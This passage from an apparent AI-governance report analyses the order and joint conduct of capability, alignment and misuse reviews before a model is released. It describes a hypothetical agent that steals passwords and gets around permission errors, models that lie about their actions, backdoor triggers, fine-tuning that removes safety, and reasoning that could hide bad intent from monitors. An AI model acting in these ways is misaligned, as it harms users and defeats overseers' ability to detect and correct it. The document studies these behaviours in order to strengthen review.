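A better reason to start with capability is that testing a dangerous model can be dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with Critical capability even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model Astra. Reviewers who received Astra before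 those evaluations could have been handling a more dangerous model than they knew.

A developer could also run capability first and then the other two reviews together. For the coding agent, the main choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Expected reviewer-days | Expected calendar days | Calendar days if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, capability, alignment | 14.05 | 14.05 | 17 |
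| Capability, misuse, alignment | 14.35 | 14.35 | 17 |
| Capability, alignment, misuse | 15.30 | 15.30 | 17 |
| Capability, then the other two together | 16.25 | 11.50 | 12 |
| All three together | 17.00 | 10.00 | 10 |

I expect most developers to prefer one of the last two rows, because the gap between the best and worst sequences is tiny compared with the week that a successful candidate would otherwise spend waiting.

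### Schedule pressure on the last review

If the release date doesn't move, every overrun shortens the last review. If the developer allows 17 days for the coding agent and the first two reviews each take 20% longer than planned, misuse and capability take 14.4 days under the ratio rule, which leaves the alignment reviewer 2.6 of the 5 days they need. With the same overruns but the shortest reviews first, misuse comes last and still gets 8.6 of its 10 days. The ratio rule saves about a day on average, but delays in a long review can use up the time for a short one. This would make it a bad choice for the coding agent, which steals passwords only after hours of unsupervised work.

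Reviewers have complained about shortened testing. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, *Financial Times*, 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Criddle's sources were anonymous, but their account is compatible with OpenAI's, because automation makes known tests faster to repeat but helps much less when testers don't yet know what to look for.

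Regulators can relieve some of the pressure by letting developers submit paperwork after a launch. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must normally send the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time they put it on the market. They may send it up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim report and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. They must still complete the risk assessment before the launch. A developer could similarly protect its last reviewer by guaranteeing a minimum number of working days for the review instead of setting an end date.

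### Testing an early checkpoint

Reviewers can also gain time by starting before training ends, on a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for this when the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

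The drawback of testing an earlier checkpoint is that reviewers don't assess the release candidate itself. Criddle reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the models it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice, while the company told Criddle that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Whether that is close enough depends on which review relied on the checkpoint and how the developer changed the model afterwards.

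An objection to a checkpoint is more likely than an approval to still apply to the finished model. If the half-trained coding agent can already break into a company's network, the finished one probably can too, but if it can't, a few more weeks of training may change that. Signatories of the European Code must leave a safety margin that accounts for capability gains after the assessment. OpenAI also treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, but its stated reason is that methods of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

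A margin of this kind makes sense for capability, where a developer can treat the model as one level higher than it tested. It is much harder to apply to alignment, since there is no obvious way to add a margin to a finding like "sometimes works around permission errors". Slow alignment tests on a checkpoint can still help find faults early, but the alignment reviewer also needs some time with the finished model.

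### When a fix undoes an earlier approval

When a reviewer stops a release, the developer usually fixes the fault and continues, although this report has so far treated a stop as final. For example, the misuse reviewer might find that a coding agent writes attack tools for anyone who claims to be a security researcher, and the developer might then train it on several thousand examples of refusing such requests. If many of those examples show the agent claiming that it doesn't know how to do the task, it may learn to misstate its abilities. That would matter a great deal to the alignment reviewer, who approved the agent before this training.

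Fixing an alignment problem can also make an agent easier to misuse. If the alignment reviewer reports that the agent ignores its operator's instructions, the developer may train it to be more obedient, which may also make it more likely to follow a criminal's instructions.

Suppose the misuse reviewer comes last and demands a fix, and the fix has a 20% chance of invalidating each of the two earlier approvals. If these chances are independent, both approvals survive 64% of the time (0.8²), so 36% of the releases that follow such a fix have at least one approval that is no longer valid. The figure would be 20% if every fix that invalidated one approval also invalidated the other, and 40% if no fix invalidated both.

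Order now affects safety as well as cost. Suppose that every objection leads to one fix, that the reviewer who objected approves the repaired version, and that nobody else looks at it again. With the stop rates above, the share of all releases with a stale approval is:

| Order | Releases with a stale approval |
|---|---|
| Misuse, capability, alignment | 4.6% |
| Capability, misuse, alignment | 11.3% |
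| Capability, alignment, misuse | 16.1% |

The misuse reviewer demands by far the most fixes. Those fixes can invalidate both earlier approvals if the misuse review comes last, but not if it comes first, when nobody else has approved the agent yet. A developer should therefore be wary of leaving the review that most often demands changes until the end.

This is a weaker argument against starting with capability than it might seem, because a capability review takes only two days. If the developer repeats the capability review after every misuse fix, stale approvals fall from 11.3% to 3.6%, provided that the repeat doesn't lead to another fix. The repeats take an average of 0.8 reviewer-days per candidate.

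An approval is stale when the model has changed since the review and nobody has checked the new version. A stale approval differs from a miss because the changed model may be safe, and the reviewer might readily approve it again.

### Evidence that further training damages safety

The 20% figure is invented, but researchers have shown that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on very different subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

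Betley's group ran two comparisons that can help developers decide what to re-test. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code didn't become misaligned either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The two insecure datasets contained nearly the same answers but had very different effects, so a developer who looked only at the code could not have told which one would invalidate the alignment approval.

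The retrained model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so a misuse reviewer who repeated the usual refusal tests could have approved a model that would have alarmed an alignment reviewer. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on insecure code that appeared only after a trigger phrase, and the model was misaligned only when that phrase was present. Even a repeated alignment review could miss this kind of damage if it tested the model without the phrase.

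Few developers would train a release candidate on deliberately insecure code, but ordinary data can also do harm, to a lesser degree. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten examples written for the purpose, for less than $0.20. They also trained Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, which raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 0.3% to 16.1%.

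As a precaution, developers can mix safety examples into the new training data. When Qi's group tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model became less harmful but was still less safe than it had been originally. Both groups worked with models that are now old. Their experiments show that a fix to one behaviour can invalidate the approval of a very different one, but not how often this happens when the developer is careful. A developer that repeats its reviews after each fix could measure the rate from its own records.

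*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused this behaviour. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and repeating every existing review would not have added one.

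### Freezing the version or repeating the reviews

The simplest protection is to freeze the candidate. The developer changes nothing until all the reviewers have finished, and then makes all the repairs at once. Every reviewer assesses the same version, which makes their findings easier to compare. But the repaired agent is a new candidate, and the earlier approvals may not apply to it, so the developer still has to decide what to test again. Freezing also hardly reduces the number of repairs in the coding agent's case. Of 100 candidates, 49 would need a batch of repairs, compared with 55 separate repairs if the developer fixed each fault as it came up.

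Repeating every review after every change removes stale approvals, but it gives each reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Under the earlier figures, each reviewer has another 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe agent. If the developer tried and failed to fix a hazard, the reviewer who caught it the first time has a 30% chance of missing it the second time, unless they know exactly what to look for. A developer could exploit this by resubmitting the model until it passes.

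The developer could instead repeat only the reviews that the change might affect. If the developer tightens the classifier without changing the model, a capability result for the bare model still holds. If the developer gives the agent a new tool, the capability and alignment reviewers both need to repeat their reviews, and the misuse reviewer probably does too. Retraining is harder to judge, because Betley's group found effects that nobody would have predicted from the subject of the training.

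Short checks could help to decide which approvals have gone stale. Assume that after a late misuse fix, the developer spends half a day checking capability and a day checking alignment, and repeats the full review wherever a check finds a problem. Assume also that each check detects 80% of stale approvals and raises no false alarms. The options are then:

| What the developer repeats | Reviewer-days | Chance of a remaining stale approval |
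|---|---|---|
| The misuse review only | 10.0 | 36% |
| The misuse review, with short checks for the others | 12.6 | 7.8% |
| All three reviews | 17.0 | 0% |

The short checks remove most of the problem and take 2.6 reviewer-days. Repeating the reviews in full takes another 4.4, which is not much for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. It doesn't have to delay the release either, because the other two reviewers can finish within the ten days that the misuse review takes anyway. Whenever a fix sends the candidate back to the slowest review, the developer might as well repeat the others alongside it. Short checks make more sense when the fix came from a quick review and repeating everything would delay the launch.

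### What the rules require for updated models

The European Commission's Code comes closest to selective repetition. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable. It doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This is sensible, but the developer has to judge which parts those are, and narrow retraining makes that difficult.

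The Code is stricter about timing. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification for release, the developer must finish a full assessment before putting the change on the market. Relevant changes include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new uses. Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

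METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply these rules. METR wrote it for a hypothetical company and does not present it as a recommendation. The company would run light tests after each phase of post-training (training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data), before giving the model new tools, and before letting new teams use it. It would repeat the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, propensities or configuration changed materially. METR also quotes Commission guidelines that count everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. An update therefore remains subject to the duties that applied to the original.

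OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets the European Code and California's law on frontier AI, is looser than the Code in places. Signatories of the Code "will" conduct lighter tests at trigger points, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so, for example when it releases an updated model. A more important difference concerns the six-month update, which the Code lets a developer skip if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, its tools and access) have not changed. OpenAI's exception mentions only capabilities, so a model that became more deceptive but no more capable would qualify for it and not for the Code's. OpenAI separately promises a new assessment for models under the EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such a change could therefore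 still lead to a new assessment if somebody noticed it.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, has the same emphasis on capability. It covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, and changes in deployment that make an existing report no longer reasonably applicable. But if a model was below the High threshold, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is a reasonable way to save effort in a capability review, but a poor guide to when an alignment approval is out of date, because training GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave worse without making it more capable.

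Under the European Code, a signatory has to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. Individual reviewers could do the same when they sign an approval. The alignment reviewer of the coding agent might write that their approval lapses if the developer retrains the model, lets it work unsupervised for longer than the test sessions lasted, or gives it access to stored passwords. The developer would then know before making a late fix which reviewers it has to call back, and it would be harder to argue under deadline pressure that a change was too small to matter.

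## Whether joint review finds hazards that separate reviews miss

Separate reviews can miss an interaction hazard because each reviewer may correctly report that their own half of the hazard is tolerable. A developer can therefore release the coding agent with such a hazard even after freezing the agent and repeating every review after every fix. Joint review could catch these hazards, but it has drawbacks. There appears to be no published controlled comparison of sequential and joint review for AI releases, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

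### Two moderate findings that make a serious one

Suppose the capability reviewer gives the coding agent permission to attack a series of servers like those of an ordinary company, and it breaks into 20% of them. This reviewer objects only above 50%, so they approve. The alignment reviewer watches what the agent does when a permission error blocks its work. In 2% of these sessions, it tries to get around the error, against its instructions. This reviewer's limit is 5%, so they approve too. The misuse reviewer finds that the classifier blocks nearly all requests for attack tools. The figures are invented.

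Suppose a customer runs 10,000 sessions a month in which the agent meets a permission error, and the agent tries to get past the error in 200 of them. If 20% of those attempts succeed, then 40 times a month the agent breaks into a system that its instructions put off limits. The classifier doesn't help, because it looks for harmful requests from users and nobody has made one. The capability reviewer assumed that the agent would attack only when someone asked it to, and the alignment reviewer assumed that its attempts would fail. In a joint review, each could have corrected the other's assumption.

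Multiplying the two rates gives only a guess. Nearly all 200 attempts might succeed if the agent tries only when it sees a way in, and perhaps none would if it tries mainly when it is stuck on a well-defended system. The separate findings fit anywhere from 0 to 200 intrusions a month, so reviewers who only swap reports will see that there may be a problem but not how big it is. To find out, they need to run a new test in which the agent meets realistic barriers it has no permission to break, and count how often it both tries and succeeds.

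Tightening the separate limits is a poor substitute for joint review. Assume the two rates do multiply and the developer would accept at most ten intrusions per 10,000 sessions. An agent at both of the current limits would cause 250. Limits of 10% for capability and 1% for disobedience would keep the number to ten, but they would also block an agent that can break into half the servers and disobeys in only 0.1% of sessions, which would cause five. No pair of fixed limits can allow every acceptable agent and block every unacceptable one, because the acceptable level of one property depends on the level of the other.

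Developers have already had to consider such combinations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident together with Astra's possible Critical cyber capability as reasons for the company to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. Either would have been worrying alone, so the hazard did not come only from their combination.

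In September OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was sometimes dishonest about its actions, pushed ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). These alignment findings were enough to stop the release. The same behavior would have been less dangerous in a model with little skill at intrusion, and a reviewer who saw only the alignment results might have let it pass.

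### What reviewers can lose by talking

The main objection to joint review is that it can remove the independence that makes several reviewers worth having. If the capability reviewer opens a meeting by saying that the agent cannot get out of its test environment, the alignment reviewer may not check the network logs. If the capability reviewer is wrong, the two now share a blind spot, with the effect on misses described earlier. Rank makes this worse, because a recently hired reviewer may find it hard to keep objecting after a vice-president has called the problem minor.

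Only the alignment reviewer can find that the agent steals passwords, and does so 70% of the time. If colleagues talk the reviewer out of a quarter of the reviewer's correct objections, the detection rate falls to 52.5%. The one-objection rule doesn't protect against this, because the withdrawn objections never reach the person who decides.

Discussion can also remove mistaken objections. If it removed half of each reviewer's mistaken objections, the rate of false stops would fall from 27.1% to 14.3%. Whether a joint review does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how well the group can tell mistaken objections from correct ones.

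### Evidence from software inspections

Software engineers have long combined separate and joint review. In a typical code inspection, each reviewer reads the code alone, and then the team meets to collect the defects. When Lawrence Votta studied 50 design inspections, he found that only about 5% of defects came to light in the meeting. Watts Humphrey had put the figure at about 25%, and many engineers believed that group interaction in the meeting revealed most defects.

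Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, compared ways of organizing inspections on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months they ran 88 inspections, with reviewers drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team met.

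| Comparison | Effect on defects found | Effect on time before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer or two | Two found more | None |
| Two reviewers or four | None | None |
| One team of four or two teams of two | None | None without repairs in between |
| Repairs between two teams, or none | No clear effect | With teams of two, a median of 20 days instead of 10 |

The last row comes closest to comparing sequential and parallel review, and it favours parallel review because the repairs took time and brought no clear benefit. But only nine inspections had repairs in between, because Porter's group stopped using that arrangement when it proved slow.

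Across all the inspections, teams first discovered 30% of defects at the meeting. But meetings also dropped an average of 26% of the issues that reviewers brought, and teams of four dropped more than teams of two. Most of the dropped issues were probably not real defects, since only 13% of the issues raised in private reading turned out to be. But nobody knew how many real defects were dropped too, and Porter and colleagues suggest that these losses may be one reason the larger teams did no better. In an earlier experiment with graduate students, Porter had found that the defects lost at meetings offset those gained.

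Every team in the Lucent experiment met, so the 30% figure does not quite measure the benefit of meeting. At the meeting, one reviewer paraphrased the code aloud a few lines at a time, and a second careful reading in private might have found as much. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) directly compared meeting with working separately, using 24 groups of three. Groups that met did not find significantly more defects, though they reported fewer false ones.

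These results suggest that colleagues with the same job gain little from meeting, but they are weaker evidence about specialists. The Lucent reviewers all had the same general instruction to find defects, in pieces of code averaging about 300 lines. Capability, alignment and misuse reviewers look for different things with different tests, so they have more to tell one another. An interaction hazard is also harder for one specialist to spot alone than a faulty line of code is.

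Even on the highest of these estimates, people working alone found 70% of the defects, so replacing separate work with a joint review would probably be a mistake. How reviews are arranged may also matter less than how good the tests are. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) returned to the Lucent data in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* because team size and the number and order of sessions left so much of the variation unexplained. For the coding agent, a good way to test long unsupervised sessions might help more than any change in who meets with whom.

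### Groups that don't pool what they know

Specialists in a joint review may still fail to share information that their colleagues lack. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. They wrote the profiles so that one candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only a few of that candidate's good points, so a rival looked better to most of them. Together, the members of each of these groups had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose the best candidate.

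Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only when members combine what each of them knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew than on facts only some members knew, and groups that brought out more of these unshared facts made better decisions.

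An interaction hazard has the same structure. The capability reviewer knows about the 20% success rate and the alignment reviewer knows about the 2% of sessions, while everyone knows that the agent did well in the demonstration and that customers are waiting. A meeting could easily spend an hour on the demonstration instead of on the two reviewers' findings.

Separate votes would also have gone to the wrong candidate, so this result doesn't support keeping reviewers apart. The students did better when they had all the facts before they talked. Release reviewers could come closer to that by reading one another's reports and logs. They also know who specialises in what, and they can look things up, whereas the students had to work from memory. But a release review produces far more evidence than three short profiles, and nobody tells the reviewers that the pieces fit together. The experiments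 show how groups perform when there is a hidden profile, but not how often a release candidate has one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators and engineers can also each know about part of a hazard without anyone knowing about all of it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

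In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The FAA knew something about MCAS, but the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to recognise the implications of MCAS. Boeing had also changed the design during certification without consistently updating its safety assessments, and had not evaluated possible effects on the flight deck. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had known the details.

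The flight-deck effects are the clearest case of an interaction. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, make the pilots' control column shake as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended MCAS activation had not included the shaking or the alerts, so the test pilots did not face the combination of problems that the pilots on the two flights did.

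Release reviewers could make the same mistake by testing each fault alone and assuming that someone else will cope with it. They could also, like Boeing, let an early assessment stand after the design has changed. But engineers specified MCAS and could in principle have traced every system that used the faulty sensor. No comparable design document shows how a language model's skill at intrusion connects to its habit of ignoring permission errors, so joint reviewers have to rely more on testing the whole system and less on reading its design.

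The accidents are also weak evidence of how much joint review helps. After a crash, investigators will usually find that somebody had relevant information, and aircraft with equally fragmented paperwork may have flown safely for decades. The panel also found other problems, including limited FAA involvement in the assessment of MCAS, and better communication between the groups might not have made up for that.

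### How a safety case connects the findings

A safety case gives joint reviewers something definite to examine. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend safety cases both for developers' own decisions and for government regulation. With the whole argument on paper, a reviewer can question how its parts fit together as well as whether each one is true. For the coding agent, part of the argument might look like this:

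```
CLAIM: The agent will not break into systems outside its task.

This holds if, in every session, at least one of these is true:

  A. It cannot break in.                 Evidence: fails on 80% of servers
  B. It does not try.                    Evidence: obeys in 98% of blocked sessions
  C. Something stops it if it tries.     Evidence: classifier blocks harmful requests
```

The separate reviewers have approved the evidence for A, B and C, but the claim does not follow. A and B both have exceptions, and nobody has shown that the exceptions never coincide. The evidence for C covers what users ask for but not what the agent does on its own. Once the argument is written out, a reviewer can see these gaps without special knowledge of cyberattacks.

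Safety engineers can build such arguments with fault tree analysis, which McDermid and colleagues describe as starting from a hazard and working down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis works in the other direction, from the failure of one component up to its effect on the system. Separate reviews of a model resemble failure modes and effects analysis, because each reviewer starts from one property and asks what it could lead to. A joint review can add fault tree analysis by starting from the intrusion.

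Under the framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an AI developer first assesses the parts of a system, then looks for ways that interactions between them could cause an unacceptable outcome and argues that these are unlikely too.

Some links concern how far one finding can be trusted because of another. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, plans to assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers, as quoted by thezvi:

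- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If the last claim is false, the models could have hidden their attempts, so the lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence for the third claim. A reviewer who approved the internal-use records without knowing how well the monitors worked would be too confident.

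Reviewers can test some links directly. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions inside the company, this time with new monitoring. Earlier evaluations had missed these actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. The replay tested the model and its safeguard together, which separate tests of obedience and of the monitor could not have done. But OpenAI already knew that the model had misbehaved in these situations, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

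### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest public example of people examining such an argument together. Google DeepMind had published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

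Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance and safety organisations, Arcadia Impact and SaferAI, and had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and evaluation. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns. They then worked out together how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and built counter-arguments to the most important parts of the case. Two members checked the logic by taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work.

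Several of the gaps Barrett and colleagues found were in the scope of DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether the "model" included its tools, memory and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's wider safety framework assesses misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research separately, which Barrett and colleagues point out leaves out risks from misuse and misalignment combined. They could not tell whether the case was meant to cover a scheming model that a human was also misusing, so no one was clearly responsible for assessing that combined hazard.

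The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

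CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents show that ordinary controls can let a harmful change through, and DeepMind had offered little evidence that they would stop one. But both were honest mistakes, so they don't show that a saboteur could get such a change approved.

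The reviewers found the test results more convincing. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on DeepMind's own tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. Someone checking only whether the tests ran properly could have approved them all without noticing that the argument depended on the second claim.

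This review is good evidence that people examining a whole argument can find important gaps, but it doesn't show that they find more than separate reviewers would, because no comparison team worked apart. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps in finding faults but makes the number of faults hard to interpret. They had limited contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. They also could not determine whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The review took about four months of full-time work by one person, which would seriously delay a developer that releases a model every few weeks, unless the reviewers started well before the model was finished.

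### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The documentation would cover alignment, containment and monitoring in a single argument. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

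These subjects belong together because a decision about one can undermine another. For example, monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the automated graders that reward the model during training also read this reasoning, the model may learn to leave those signs out without behaving any better. OpenAI recommends that the graders not see it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An alignment team working alone might consider such training a success, and the monitoring team would then find fewer signs of bad intentions even though the model's behavior had not improved.

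OpenAI also wants to test its containment by having the models it has to contain attack the test environment, using versions saved during the training run. A general security audit could miss weaknesses that only a model that skilled would find.

The proposal includes a formal dissent. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes an independent assessment of the risk, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, whose powers the next section describes. This puts the dissenter's doubts in writing, so they cannot be talked away in a meeting. However, the dissenter starts from a finished argument, and may dispute its details while accepting its account of what the risks are. Barrett's group recommends that reviewers work out the possible routes to harm before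 they look at the developer's list.

Thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that they relied on listing risks. A joint argument can connect only hazards that someone has thought to include, so it helps much more with known properties that combine badly than with dangers nobody has imagined.

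The September guidelines cover training, not release, and customer misuse is not one of their three subjects, so a release review would have to add it. In November OpenAI described a broader approach. At each stage, including release to outsiders, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is the right question for an interaction hazard, though OpenAI has not shown how often asking it has changed a decision.

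### Separate findings first, joint examination second

The evidence favours having reviewers work alone first and together afterwards. Code inspectors did most of their finding in private, and the students did better when everyone had all the facts before the discussion. Barrett's group recommends the same order, to avoid groupthink while keeping the benefit of discussion. For the coding agent, it could work as follows:

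1. Each reviewer writes down their findings and verdict before hearing the others'. They include moderate findings that don't justify an objection, and anything they have assumed about another reviewer's subject.
2. All three read the full reports and can consult the logs.
3. They choose the harms that they most want to rule out, trace how the findings could combine to cause them, and run new tests where the answer is unclear.
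4. They may change their verdicts, but the originals stay on file, and only the reviewer who made an objection can withdraw it.

The moderate findings matter most for interaction hazards. If the capability reviewer reports only "approved", nobody else will learn about the 20% success rate. A list of assumptions would also help, because the alignment reviewer could correct one such as "the agent attacks only when asked".

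Reviewers who write down a verdict first may defend it instead of reconsidering it. They could reduce this problem by exchanging evidence before they reveal their verdicts. The rule about withdrawing objections cannot fully protect a junior reviewer, because a colleague can still press them to withdraw, but it does leave a record that they objected.

In the earlier example, parallel reviews took 17 reviewer-days and 10 calendar days. Adding two days of joint examination by all three reviewers would raise these totals to 23 reviewer-days and 12 calendar days. Suppose that 2% of the candidates that pass the separate reviews have an interaction hazard, and that the joint examination finds half of these hazards and wrongly stops 5% of the other candidates. Among 1,000 such candidates, it would prevent 10 misses and add 49 false stops. Leaving aside the extra working time, the joint examination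 would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about five times as bad as a false stop. If it found only a tenth of the hazards, a miss would have to be more than about 25 times as bad.

These rates are invented, and the detection rate most needs measuring. A developer that plants faults in test versions of a model, as suggested earlier, could include pairs of moderate faults and see whether its reviewers connect them. It could also record which findings reviewers had in writing before they met, which emerged from the joint examination, and which the group dropped. Checking whether dropped findings later proved correct would show how many valid findings the discussions had lost, which Porter's group could not tell from its own data.

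## Who can stop a release at the main developers

Suppose the coding agent's alignment reviewer finds the password theft and still objects to the release after the joint examination. If the reviewer had a veto, the release would stop. Under the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, someone more senior decides instead, using the objection as evidence. The companies differ in who decides, who can reverse the decision, and how much of this they have written down.

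### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board

OpenAI's staff record their findings in the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, reads the reports and makes a recommendation. Under Appendix B of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a release by withholding it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

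The committee's powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general published her conditions for not opposing the change. Under those conditions, the committee stays with the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board. The committee has a full veto, which appears to be the strongest formal power to stop a release at any of the four developers.

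The committee can use that power only if it hears about a problem in time. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, OpenAI could release a model that the advisory group never discusses. If the coding agent's reviewers recorded the password habit as a minor fault, the agent could presumably pass its safety review without the advisory group or the committee learning of the habit.

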